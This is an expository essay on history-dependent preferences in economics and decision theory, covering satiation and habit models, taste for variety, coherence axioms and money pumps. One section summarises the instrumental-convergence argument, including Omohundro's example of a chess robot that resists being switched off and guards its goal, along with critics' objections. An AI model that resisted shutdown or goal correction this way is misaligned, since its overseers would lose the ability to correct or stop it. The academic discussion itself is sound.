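# History-dependent preferences: satiation, novelty and changing goals in formal models of agents

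## What it means to value whole histories

In economics and decision theory, a utility function gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes an agent prefers. An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a household, an animal or a program that controls a robot. Economists and computer scientists usually score single moments, such as what someone consumes this month or where a robot is now, and add up the scores. But an outcome can also be an entire course of events, which gets a single number. An agent that scores whole courses of events can tire of what it has had, or want something because it is new, without its preferences changing.

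Suppose a diner prefers curry to soup but does not want curry for a fourth night in a row. If a curry scores 3, a soup scores 2, and the value of four dinners is the sum of their scores, then four curries total 12 and three curries followed by soup total 11, so curry every night ranks higher. Changing the scores does not help, because as long as curry outscores soup, replacing a soup with a curry always raises the total. Giving the fourth night its own scores does not help either. The diner wants soup that night after three curries but curry after three soups, so soup would have to score both higher and lower than curry on the same night.

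A score for the whole sequence can represent both preferences with one unchanging rule. The rule keeps the 3 points for each curry and the 2 for each soup, but subtracts 2 points for any curry that follows three others. Four curries then total 10, while three curries followed by soup total 11. After three soups, a curry brings the total to 9 and a fourth soup brings it to 8. The diner has a *history-dependent preference*, which is a preference between present options that varies with what has already happened. Hers is a case of *satiation*, in which the value of having more of something falls because of how much the agent has recently had.

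### Histories, policies and rewards

Each evening the diner orders curry or soup, but there is a one-in-four chance that the kitchen has run out of curry and sends soup whatever she ordered. Her order is an action, and the dish that arrives is an observation. A *history* is the full sequence of actions and observations, up to a given time or to the end. A *policy* is a rule that picks the next action, or the probability of each action, for every history so far. An example is "order curry unless the last three dishes were curry".

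The policy and the kitchen together determine the probability of every history. The *expected utility* of a policy is the sum of every history's utility multiplied by its probability. On the first evening alone, ordering curry has an expected utility of ¾ × 3 + ¼ × 2 = 2.75, against 2 for ordering soup. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) defines goals in this way. The agent has preferences over histories, and the environment only limits which histories can occur.

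Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error, usually starts instead from *reward*, a number the program receives at each step. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives the example of a maze where every step earns −1, so the shortest way out earns the highest total. The standard setting is a *Markov decision process*, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of moving from each state to each other state under each action, and a reward for each such move. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on anything earlier.

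If the state records only that it is dinner time, the reward for a curry has to be the same every night, so it can't reflect the diner's satiation. If the state also includes a count of the curries she has just had in a row, the reward can fall from 3 to 1 when the count reaches three. Such a count is a *memory state*, a summary of the past that contains everything about it that the agent's preferences depend on. A small memory state is enough for the diner, but other preferences may depend on the whole record.

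### Adding up moments

The usual formula in economics is a discounted sum:

U = u(c₀) + δ·u(c₁) + δ²·u(c₂) + …

Here c₀ is what the agent consumes now, c₁ what it consumes in the next period, and so on. The function u scores a single period, and δ, usually a little below 1, gives later periods less weight. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, δ is 1/1.05, and a pleasure ten years away counts about 61 percent as much as the same pleasure today. Utility of this form is *time-separable*, meaning that it is a sum of scores for single periods, each unaffected by what came before.

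*Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) traces the formula to a 1937 article by the economist Paul Samuelson, who thought it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise such a sum. Tjalling Koopmans derived the formula from a set of axioms in 1960, but he did not claim that it was realistic either. It caught on anyway, which Frederick and colleagues attribute to its simplicity and its similarity to compound interest. The formula assumes what they call consumption independence, which means that whether someone prefers an Italian or a Thai restaurant tonight must not depend on whether she ate Italian last night. They see no compelling reason for this assumption, and neither did Samuelson or Koopmans. Samuelson remarked in 1952 that the wine he drank yesterday could be expected to affect his choice between wine and milk today.

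People asked to plan a sequence do not always value it as the sum of its parts. In *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, Loewenstein and Prelec (1993) had 51 visitors to a Chicago museum choose between plans for five Saturday dinners. In one pair of plans, a fancy French dinner fell on either the first or the third weekend and every other dinner was at home; 88 percent chose the third weekend. In the other pair, both plans also ended with an exquisite lobster dinner, and 51 percent chose the first weekend for the French dinner. If visitors valued each plan by adding up scores for its individual dinners, the lobster would add the same amount to both plans and nobody would switch, but at least 39 percent did. The dinners were imaginary and the sample was small, but indifference is a poor explanation, since visitors who did not care would have split evenly over the first pair too.

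Loewenstein and Prelec's formula adds two terms to the total, one for how much the sequence improves and one for how unevenly it spreads the good dinners. Someone who likes improvement, but dislikes unevenness strongly enough, makes both majority choices.

That formula is a case of a general utility function over histories, U(h), which gives each complete history h a number and places no restriction on how the parts combine. With two dishes and no discounting, adding up a score for each dinner requires only two scores, however long the diner lives. A general function may need a separate number for each of the 16 possible sequences of four dinners, and for each of more than a billion sequences of thirty. One can still turn U into a stream of rewards by rewarding the agent at each step with the resulting change in U, but Bowling and colleagues point out that computing this reward can require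 a complete memory of the past.

A general U must also assign a value to histories that stop early, which a sum of rewards does implicitly. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) faced this problem in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, which extends AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a reinforcement learner, from reward sums to a much wider class of utility functions over histories. In one example, a safe action gives a reward of 1 per step, while a risky one gives 2 but has an even chance of ending the history before the reward arrives. With each step weighted half as much as the one before, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth ⅔. This calculation assumes that a history earns nothing more after it ends, but a general U could score an early end higher or lower.

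### What a utility function can look at

Utility functions also differ in what they take as input, which matters for later cases. A function over *states of the world* assigns utility based only on how things are at a given moment. If the diner cared only about having £100 in her account on Friday, every way of reaching that balance would have the same utility.

The value of a function over *sequences of observations* depends only on what the agent observes, and in what order. The rule about a fourth curry is an example, because it depends only on the dishes that arrive. Under such a function, a soup she ordered and a soup the kitchen sent in place of curry count as the same event.

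A function over *sequences of observations together with the agent's own actions* can assign different values to those soups. If the diner hates asking for curry and not getting it, she ranks "ordered curry, got soup" below "ordered soup, got soup", although the same dish arrived. This domain is the widest of the three, since a function over it can ignore the actions. It also allows some very odd agents, including ones that value certain movements of their own and nothing that results from them.

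### Two claims about rational agents

An agent is *coherent* if its preferences satisfy the axioms under which it can be described as maximising expected utility. A long tradition holds that any rational agent must be coherent. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard axioms in the 1940s, and Bowling and colleagues restate them for gambles over histories. *Completeness* means that, given any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. *Transitivity* means that if the agent ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C. *Independence* means, for example, that an agent that prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss that gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to the same toss with a banana in place of the apple. *Continuity* means that if the agent ranks the banana between the apple and the chocolate,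 the coin can be weighted so that the agent is indifferent between a toss for the apple or chocolate and getting the banana for certain. Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function U over histories such that the agent always ranks gambles by their expected U.

The usual argument for accepting the axioms is that an agent that breaks them can lose out by its own standards. In a conference talk transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) described someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. This person drives in circles, using up time and energy, and never ends up better off. The same problem can arise in trading. A *money pump* is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that together leave it worse off by its own standards.

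None of the four axioms mentions time, and the curry diner satisfies all of them. Frederick and colleagues stress that the independence axiom differs from consumption independence. The axiom concerns outcomes that might have happened but did not, while consumption independence concerns outcomes the person experiences at other times. Representing preferences as a sum of rewards requires a further condition. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, start from one they call memorylessness, which says that putting the same experience before two prospects never reverses the agent's preference between them. Putting three nights of curry before tonight's choice does reverse the diner's preference, so she is coherent but not memoryless. It is less clear how much behaviour coherence rules out once U can score any history, and on one well-known construction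 it rules out none.

The other claim is *instrumental convergence*: agents with very different *final goals*, the things they want for their own sake, would find the same means useful, such as survival and resources. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007), the paper behind the talk, argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro's example in the talk is a robot that wants only to play chess. It resists being switched off, because then it would play no more games. It also protects its goal, because it might stop playing if it had a different one. More space, time, matter and energy would help it too, as they help with almost any goal. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) gives the best-known version of the claim, which is that certain means raise the chance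 of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom noted that even an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could go on using spare resources to check that it had really made 32. He also allowed exceptions: an agent can sometimes have reason to change its own final goals, and one that lacks the technology to gather resources easily may not find more of them worth the effort.

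Philosophers disagree about whether agents will seek power because it is useful for most goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to Bostrom's inference from usefulness to pursuit. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he has other goals too. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most ends but doubts that it has much predictive value.

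Defining utility over whole histories bears on both claims and on what it means to have a goal. We use the eight cases that follow to examine three questions about this approach.

1. If an agent may score histories in any way at all, does coherence still rule anything out?
2. Do survival and resources remain useful for most goals when the goals concern histories?
3. Can anyone tell a goal that changes apart from a fixed goal that describes the change?

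The third question already arises with the diner. Someone who saw only her orders could conclude either that she lost her taste for curry on Thursday or that she had been following one rule since Monday.

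## A person reliving one day: taste for variety as a fixed utility function

In the film *Groundhog Day* (1993), Phil Connors wakes up every morning to the same day in the same small town. At first he enjoys doing as he likes without consequences, but after a while the town's few amusements depress him. *A Taste for Variety* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Karos and Lehrer, 2024) works out how well Phil could have done if he had never escaped. Phil knows all his options, and the town resets every night, so any change in what a day is worth to him comes from his own past. If he still prefers mixing his options to repeating the best one, he has a *taste for variety*. Trying something to learn about it is a different motive, covered later with learning agents.

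Each of Phil's options has a fixed basic value, and what it is worth on a given day depends on how often he has already chosen it:

value today = basic value × (1 − fatigue × share of past days spent on it)

Fatigue is a number greater than 0 and at most 1. Fatigue and the basic values stay fixed, and only Phil's record changes, so a single function can score every life he might lead in the loop.

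### Why choosing the best option each day goes badly

Suppose fatigue is 1 and Phil can spend each day out (basic value 10) or in bed (basic value 1). If he goes out every day, the first day is worth 10 and every later day is worth 0, because he spent all his past days the same way.

Suppose instead that he picks whatever is worth more that morning, which Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues call a greedy strategy. On day 1 he goes out, which is worth 10. On day 2 another day out would be worth 0, so he stays in bed, which is worth 1. On day 3 a day out is worth 5, and he keeps going out as its value falls to 3.33, 2.5, 2 and eventually 1. By the morning of day 12 he has had ten days out and one in bed, and both options are worth exactly 10/11. In the long run he goes out on about ten days in eleven and averages 10/11, or about 0.91, a day.

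He can do much better. Suppose he goes out on a share x of all days. A day out is then worth 10 × (1 − x) and a day in bed is worth x, so his long-run average is

x × 10(1 − x) + (1 − x) × x = 11x(1 − x)

This has a maximum of 2.75, three times the value from greedy choice, when x is one half. With two options and a fatigue of 1, an even split is best whatever the basic values are.

Greedy Phil overuses the better option because he ignores that each day out makes later days out worth less. He goes out more and more until the two options are worth the same *today*. Under the even split, a day out is worth 5 and a day in bed 0.5, so on half of all mornings he has to turn down something ten times better, which nobody considering only that day would do. The best mix instead equalises how much the long-run average changes when Phil does slightly more of either option. An extra day out adds its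 own value but lowers the value of other days out. When he already goes out on ten days in eleven, the gain is about 0.91 and the loss is about 9.09.

Greedy choice can still do badly when fatigue is weaker. With a fatigue of 0.9, greedy Phil goes out every day and his average falls towards 1, while the best steady mix has him out about 55 percent of the time and averages about 3.05. Going out every day is the best steady plan only if fatigue is 0.45 or less.

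### When a steady mix is good enough

Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues call a plan stationary if the share of days spent on each option converges. The greedy plan and the even split are both stationary. Whether Phil can beat the best stationary plan depends on how he evaluates an endless sequence of days, because under some plans his average payoff never converges.

In the paper's example, Phil alternates stretches of days out and days in bed, each as long as all his time in the loop before it. His average to date rises to about 3.23 by the end of every stretch of days out and falls to about 1.85 by the end of every stretch in bed. If he scores a life by the lowest level that the average keeps returning to, this plan is worse than the even split. The paper's main theorem is that, under this scoring, no plan beats the best stationary one. The same result holds as closely as one likes if he discounts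 the future only slightly and the effect of past days fades slowly enough. If he scores a life by the *highest* level that the average keeps returning to, some other plan beats every stationary one whenever the best stationary plan mixes options with different basic values.

Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues also prove that this last way of scoring, although it ignores the bad stretches, gives the average Phil could reach over a very long but finite number of days. If he knew when the loop would end, he could therefore beat 2.75 by spending more of the early days in bed and saving days out for later, when each one spoils fewer of the days that remain. An observer could see him idle for years and then go out constantly, even though the function he was maximising never changed.

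### Satiation that wears off

In the basic fatigue formula, a day out last year tires Phil as much as one yesterday. Going out on alternate days therefore has the same long-run average as going out every day in alternate years, which is hard to reconcile with how boredom works. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues fix this in their discounted version, where older days count for less. Economic models of satiation usually include this fading from the start.

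Baucells and Sarin (2007), in *Predicting Utility Under Satiation and Habituation*, represent satiation as a stock that consumption fills and time drains. If x is the amount consumed in period t and y is the stock at the start of that period, then

utility in period t = v(yₜ + xₜ) − v(yₜ)

yₜ₊₁ = γ(yₜ + xₜ)

The function v rises more and more slowly as its input grows, so the same portion adds less when the stock is large. The retention factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the stock that carries over to the next period. If γ is 0, nothing carries over, and total utility is the usual time-separable sum.

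Taking a difference between two values of v also solves a problem with short periods. Let v be the square root, so that one slice of cake eaten at once is worth 1. If someone cuts the slice into 100 bites and a time-separable sum counts each bite as its own period, each bite is worth √0.01 = 0.1 and the slice is worth 10. In the satiation model, each bite adds only the increase in v over the bites before it. When the bites come so quickly that the stock has no time to drain, these increases add up to 1. Baucells and Sarin call this property local substitution. As the gap between two periods shrinks to nothing, one slice in each should be worth the same as two slices at once. In *Satiation in Discounted Utility*, an earlier paper on satiation alone, they point out that the model becomes ordinary discounted utility when the gap is long.

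Past consumption can also work in the opposite direction, by making people want more. In models of *habit formation*, utility comes from consumption above a customary level r, which drifts towards whatever the person has been consuming:

utility in period t = v(xₜ − rₜ)

rₜ₊₁ = αxₜ + (1 − α)rₜ

The habit speed α is also between 0 and 1. Baucells and Sarin take this version from Wathieu, whose *Habits and the Anomalies in Intertemporal Choice* (1997) uses it to explain several patterns that discounted utility handles badly. Angoshtari, Bayraktar and Young (2022), in *Optimal Consumption under a Habit-Formation Constraint*, trace models of this kind back to the late 1960s. Baucells and Sarin then combine the two effects. In the combined model only consumption above the habit counts, both for pleasure and for satiation:

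utility in period t = v(yₜ + xₜ − rₜ) − v(yₜ)

yₜ₊₁ = γ(yₜ + xₜ − rₜ)

The habit level follows the same rule as before. Setting α to 0 and starting with no habit gives the satiation model, and setting γ to 0 and starting with no stock gives the habit model.

### Four nights of curry

The diner from the first section can now have a satiation stock instead of a rule about fourth curries. Suppose she eats one portion of curry on each of four nights, starting with no stock and no habit. Let v be the square root, and let γ and α both be one half. Her stock is 0.5 after the first curry, 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 after the second, and 0.875 after the third. The second curry is therefore worth √1.5 − √0.5, or about 0.52. With these numbers the habit level follows the same path as the stock, but in the habit model the second curry is worth √0.5, or about 0.71.

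| Night | No carry-over | Satiation | Habit | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| Total, before rounding | 4.00 | 2.41 | 2.56 | 1.55 |

Satiation and habit look similar here because each makes a repeated curry less enjoyable, but they differ in what happens if she skips one. In the satiation model, an evening without curry is worth 0, so she gains 0.52 by having it on the second night. In the habit model, an evening without curry falls short of what she has come to expect. Baucells and Sarin weight shortfalls 2.25 times as heavily as gains, in line with evidence that losses hurt more than equal gains please. Skipping curry is then worth −1.59, and having it leaves her 2.30 better off than skipping it. One earlier curry roughly halves the benefit of having the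 next one in the satiation model and more than doubles it in the habit model.

Suppose she can now choose between curry and soup each night, and only satiation is at work. Soup never satiates her and is worth 0.42 a night. If she looks at one night at a time, she always picks curry, because even the fourth is worth 0.43, and her total is 2.41. The best of the 16 possible plans is curry, soup, soup, curry, which totals 2.55. The two soups are worth about 0.13 less than curry on those nights, but the break from curry raises the value of the last one from 0.43 to 0.71. Curry is best on the first night, when nothing has yet satiated her, and on the last, when it can't reduce the value of a later dinner. Baucells and Sarin find a similar pattern when people can vary the amount they consume. With satiation alone and no discounting, the best plan is to consume the most in the first and last periods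 and a constant amount in between.

The diner also has no reason to abandon this plan halfway. On the second night, the best plan for her three remaining dinners is still soup, soup, curry, even though curry would be worth more that evening. Her choices have *dynamic consistency*, meaning that she later chooses what she earlier wanted herself to choose. Wathieu's agents have it too, because they foresee how their habits will form.

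### Planning and misjudging satiation

The diner loses about 5 percent of her total by choosing greedily, while Phil lost two thirds of his. Baucells and Sarin also find a small loss, in a ten-period example with one good that satiates and is slightly habit-forming and another that does neither. Choosing the better good each time gives 3.91, and the best plan gives 4.16. The greedy sequence ranks 88th of the 1,024 possible sequences, while alternating between the goods ranks fourth, at 4.12. Only a fifth of the stock carries over to the next period, so one period without the good removes most of the satiation. The gain from planning thus depends heavily on how fast satiation fades, and an agent may get nearly all of it by following a rule of thumb.

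People seem to choose differently when they plan. Baucells and Sarin cite findings by Simonson and by Simonson and Winer that people choosing one item at a time tended to keep picking the same one, while people choosing several in advance picked a variety. This fits the idea that people neglect how today's choice affects tomorrow's enjoyment. It doesn't show which group enjoyed their choices more, because people who choose in advance might also misjudge, by overestimating how tired of an item they will get.

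A person with a history-dependent preference can also be wrong about how it will develop. Baucells and Sarin model a shopper who divides a budget of 100 for the next ten days between a food that satiates and a good that does not. If she foresees her satiation correctly, she spends 25 on the food and gets a total utility of 18.2. If she assumes that she will stay as hungry as she is in the shop, she spends 50, expects a total utility of 22.4 and gets 17.0. She may later regret the purchase because she forecast her satiation badly, even though her preferences over whole histories stayed the same.

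Habits limit how much variety is worth having. In another of their examples, a person chooses among three equally good options that satiate at the same rate. If habits form very slowly, with α at 0.01 or less, the best plan rotates through all three. At 0.05 it alternates between two and never chooses the third, and at 0.1 or more it stays with one for life. The choice of which options to keep is arbitrary. Of two people with identical utility functions, one could settle on golf and the other on tennis, and each would then miss only their own sport.

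A habit can also be expensive to keep up. Angoshtari and colleagues study people who refuse to let consumption fall below a certain fraction of their habit, an average of past consumption that gives more weight to recent consumption. Their formula implies that, at 5 percent interest, someone who will never consume less than the full habit needs wealth of 20 times its yearly cost. Someone who is willing to drop to half the habit, and whose habit adjusts at a rate of 0.5 a year, needs only about 1.7 times that cost, because the habit shrinks along with the spending. These calculations describe idealised people, and tests on household spending are covered later.

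### What the axioms ask for

The axioms in the first section guarantee that a coherent agent has *some* utility function over histories, but they do not determine its shape. A utility function with a stock of satiation or a habit level requires further conditions on how preferences respond to the past.

*Foundations of Intrinsic Habit Formation* (Rozen, 2010) builds its conditions on compensation. Someone with a habit of high consumption ranks future consumption differently from someone without it, but the right supplement, spread over time, should cancel the difference and wean her off the habit. Suppose a person's habit is always half of what she consumed in the previous period, and she now has a habit of 2. If she receives 2 extra units in this period, 1 in the next, then a half, a quarter and so on, the supplement exactly offsets the extra habit in every period, and she ranks future plans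 just as someone who started with no habit would. If no supplement could restore that ranking, her habit could not have the linear form used in these models, where a weighted sum of past consumption raises or lowers a reference level.

*On the Axiomatization of the Satiation and Habit Formation Utility Models* (He, Dyer and Butler, 2013) covers both effects with a condition called shifted difference independence. Under this condition, past consumption moves a person along her scale of enjoyment without changing the scale. After one curry the diner has a stock of 0.5, so going from 2 portions to 3 tonight adds exactly as much enjoyment as going from 2.5 to 3.5 would with a stock of zero. A habit moves her the other way. This condition yields a general model of habit and satiation, and extra conditions yield the linear versions used above.

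Both sets of axioms require more than coherence, and a person could reasonably violate them. Someone who gets sick on curry may not want it for years, which is more than a small shift along an old scale. Shifted difference independence also compares the *strength* of preferences, which a ranking of sequences does not reveal. Testing it means asking someone whether one improvement is as large as another, a more complicated question than whether she prefers one sequence to another.

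The hidden quantities are also hard to measure, which Baucells and Zhao (2020), in *Everything in Moderation*, list among the obstacles to giving up time-separable utility. To predict what the diner will order, one needs to know her retention factor and her stock when she walks in. If she had curry for lunch somewhere else, a stock calculated only from her dinners will be wrong.

### How much of the past an agent must remember

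A count of recent curries is enough memory for the diner. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, shows how to find the least that an agent needs, starting from its preferences. His method merges histories that make no difference to the agent from now on. Two histories count as equivalent if three conditions hold:

- they leave the outside world in the same state;
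- for every plan that could follow, the agent is indifferent between following it after one history and following it after the other;
- adding the same next step to both leaves them equivalent.

Each group of equivalent histories becomes one memory state. Haskell proves that this is the smallest memory that, together with the state of the outside world, lets the agent work out its preferences one step at a time. If the available choices also depend only on these two states, and some regularity conditions hold, the agent can plan with them as well as it could with the full history.

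The diner's original rule subtracts 2 points from any curry that follows three others. Suppose she has 30 dinners in all and cares only about those still to come. After 20 dinners, she could have had any of more than a million histories. Her preferences over the remaining dinners depend only on whether her current run of curries is 0, 1, 2, or at least 3, so these histories fall into four groups. With one dinner left, it matters only whether the run is at least 3, so two groups are enough.

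The other models in this section need more memory. Phil has to know how many days he has spent on each option, so after 20 days with two options his possible histories fall into 21 groups. The satiation stock is a single number, but with a retention factor of one half, no two histories merge. Last night's curry adds 1/2 to the stock, one from the night before adds 1/4, one from the night before that adds 1/8, and so on, so every sequence of curry and soup produces a different stock. In practice the diner can forget most of the sequence, since dinners more than ten nights old together contribute less than 0.001. Exact merging still keeps these histories separate, because it only joins histories between which the agent is perfectly indifferent.

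Under further conditions, Haskell splits the memory into belief, which contains what the agent needs for predicting events and evaluating risks, and taste, which contains what it needs for current utility and for weighing the present against the future. When the kitchen runs out of curry and sends soup, the diner learns something about how reliable the kitchen is, and her appetite for curry recovers a little. If the split is possible, one can tell whether she orders soup the next day because she expects curry to run out or because she is tired of it. The split is not always possible. If a bad week made her both enjoy food less and avoid gambling on the kitchen, the same memory might affect both parts, a case Haskell calls entangled.

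The construction requires a lot of information about the agent. Haskell assumes that the agent can compare any history followed by any plan with any other such pair, including the same plan after a traumatic past and after a happy one. He assumes this because preferences known only separately for each history would give no easy way to compare one history with another. But nobody chooses between pasts, so an observer cannot learn these comparisons from the agent's choices. A modeller can use the method to work out what an agent must remember, given its preferences, but it is less useful to an observer who has to infer the preferences from what the agent does.

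### Boredom and unfamiliar tastes

These models reproduce much of how people behave when they tire of things. An agent with a fixed utility function over histories will rotate its options, return to old favourites after a break, hold back before a treat and settle into habits. The models also make it harder to infer preferences from choices. On the second night the diner orders soup, although curry would be worth more to her that evening. An observer who assumed that each order showed what she liked best at the time would wrongly conclude that she liked soup more than curry.

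It is more doubtful that the models describe boredom. If 100 were added to the value of every one of Phil's days, whatever he did with it, he would still make the same choices for a given number of days. His choices therefore cannot show whether a repeated day feels unbearable or only slightly less delightful than the first. The fatigue formula also can never make a day worth less than zero, because basic values are never negative and fatigue never exceeds 1. However often Phil repeats himself, he would never give something up to avoid a day, whereas in the film he gets depressed.

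Baucells and Sarin intend their utility numbers to describe experience, with zero standing for a state that is neither satisfying nor dissatisfying. This is a stronger claim than one about choices alone, so it needs evidence about how people feel as well as what they choose. Hardly anyone would conclude that a music player feels bored because it avoids recently played songs, even though it chooses much as a bored listener would.

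Familiarity can also make people like something more. Psychologists have observed this since the 1960s, and Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues note that some found liking first rises with exposure and then falls. In Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues' own formula, exposure can only reduce liking. In the film, Phil takes up the piano, which is presumably dull for a beginner and more rewarding after a thousand lessons. A different function over histories could easily represent this, but it would need to depend on Phil's skill as well as his fatigue.

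Tastes for things the agent cannot yet conceive are a deeper problem for these models. Phil has a finite list of options from the first day, with a basic value for each, and Haskell's agents already rank every plan they could follow. But many people who say they want something new have no particular item on such a list in mind. One could add an option called "something I have never thought of", but it would need a value and a rate at which the agent tires of it, and both depend on what the thing turns out to be.

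## A traveller who pays to leave and pays to return: money pumps and the description of outcomes

Someone pays to fly to Paris, spends a few days there and pays to fly home. She ends up where she started, with less money. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, imagines the airline boasting that it has money-pumped her. The traveller isn't worried, because she wanted to go to Paris for a bit and then come home. Yet her purchases look just like those of someone with circular preferences. Whether she has lost anything depends on whether the outcome is described as being at home or as being at home after a trip to Paris.

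### Three swaps before dinner

Suppose a diner has ordered curry. She prefers curry to soup, soup to pie, and pie to curry, and she values getting the preferred dish in each pair at 3 more than the other. The waiter charges 1 for a swap. He offers her pie instead of curry, and she accepts because she gains 3 and pays 1. He then offers soup instead of the pie, and finally curry instead of the soup, and she accepts both for the same reason. She has now paid 3 and is waiting for the curry she originally ordered, so the waiter can start again.

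By her own count, each swap left her 2 better off, so she should be 6 ahead. But if each dish had a score, the three gains would be differences between scores, and differences around a loop always cancel:

(pie − curry) + (soup − pie) + (curry − soup) = 0

Her three gains add up to 9, so no set of scores can represent her preferences.

People can have understandable reasons for cyclic preferences. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) opens with an example from 1955, in which a dean can offer a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate chooses by prestige when the salaries differ by $500 and by salary when they differ by $1,000. The dean charges $20 for each change of contract, so after three changes the candidate is back at the original contract and has paid $60.

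Gustafsson does not find this version of the argument convincing, because it works only on someone who fails to look ahead. Being exploited by someone who knows more does not show that a person is irrational, so the argument must assume that the diner knows all the offers in advance. She can then see that if she took the soup, she would go on to swap it for curry and would have paid 3 for the dish she began with. She would rather keep the pie, so she accepts the first swap and refuses the second, having paid 1 for a dish she prefers to curry.

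A different series of offers catches her even when she looks ahead. The waiter announces it before he begins:

1. She can pay 1 now and have the curry, with no further offers.
2. If she declines, he will offer to replace the curry with soup, free of charge.
3. If she declines that too, he will offer to replace it with pie, also free.
4. If she declines everything, she keeps the curry and pays nothing.

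At the third step she would take the pie, since she prefers it to curry. The second step is therefore a choice between soup and pie, and she would take the soup. That makes the first step a choice between soup and a curry that costs 1. She values curry at 3 more than soup, so she pays for a curry that she could have kept for nothing, and she does so because she looked ahead.

People rarely seem to fall victim to money pumps. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) cites a review of over 100 studies of people violating the axioms, which found no evidence that anyone had pumped them for money. Gustafsson does not see this as a problem for the money-pump argument. If people escape by revising their preferences when they notice the loop, he thinks they have learned the argument's lesson.

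### The same swaps over four evenings

A second diner values each of the three dishes at 5, plus another 3 if it differs from what she ate the night before. She has a standing order for curry, and the restaurant charges 1 to change it. Over four evenings she eats curry, pie, soup and curry, and pays for three changes.

Four curries in a row would have been worth 20. Her four dinners are worth 20 + 9 = 29, or 26 after the fees, so she is 6 better off than if she had never changed her order. She made the same three swaps as the first diner, in the same sequence and at the same price, and she too ends up with her original dish and 3 less in her purse. But her gains add up, because each one comes from a different meal. The restaurant could charge her 1 every night for a year without exploiting her.

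If the waiter offers all three swaps on the same afternoon, the first diner accepts every one. The second, who had curry yesterday, pays 1 to have pie tonight and then refuses to pay for soup, because soup would be no more of a change than pie. The waiter's other series of offers doesn't work as a money pump on her either, since she turns down the curry and takes one of the free replacements. She stops swapping altogether if the fee rises above 3.

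### Staying at home, with and without cowardice

If the outcomes are dishes, the second diner's swaps form a loop, from curry to pie to soup and back to curry. The loop disappears if each outcome also includes the previous night's dinner. She chose pie after curry over a second night of curry, soup after pie over a second night of pie, and curry after soup over a second night of soup. Her choices make sense under this finer description, but redescribing outcomes in this way can excuse far too many choices.

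Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, illustrates the problem with a man called Maurice, who would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying at home would then be cowardly, whereas choosing Rome over the mountains would merely be cultured. His preferences form a loop, yet he can explain each of them. The obvious solution is to split staying at home into two outcomes, one with cowardice and one without. Maurice then ranks home without cowardice first, followed by Rome, the mountains and home with cowardice, and the loop disappears.

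But anyone can do this. Filipović describes an investor, Herb, who cares only about his returns. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is also on offer. He can split Fiat into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen", rank the first at the top and the second at the bottom, and claim to be as consistent as Maurice. The method works for any loop, so transitivity rules out no preferences unless there is a limit on how finely an agent may describe outcomes.

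This problem arises from the start for utility functions over histories. If someone offered Maurice a mountaineering trip, the offer is part of his history. A function over histories can therefore assign different utilities to an evening at home depending on what he turned down, without redescribing the outcome.

Broome proposes treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it *rational* to prefer one to the other. If staying at home really would be cowardly, Maurice has a good reason to care about the difference and may treat staying at home as two outcomes. The return on a Fiat share does not depend on which other shares the broker mentioned, so Herb must treat buying it as a single outcome, and his preferences still form a loop.

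Gustafsson needs a similar limit for the money pump. Without one, the first diner could say that a curry she paid for *when she could have had it free* is a separate and much worse outcome, rank it below soup, and refuse to pay. He proposes treating two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires indifference between them, and he argues that it requires indifference in her case.

### Who decides what matters

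Broome's remedy requires someone to judge which differences between outcomes are worth caring about. This conflicts with a view that goes back to David Hume, that we can use reason to check whether a person's desires are consistent but not to criticise the desires themselves. Decision theory was supposed to follow that view. Broome accepts the conflict and uses it as an argument against the Humeans.

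Filipović changes the example so that Maurice, if he stayed at home, would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly for having refused to go and see some. It is hard to say whether feeling silly is a good enough reason to count staying at home with and without that feeling as two outcomes. If it is, Herb's dislike of buying Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen is hard to exclude, since both are unpleasant feelings caused by a particular alternative. If it isn't, the theory requires Maurice to ignore something that matters to him, and he may wonder what he gains by being rational.

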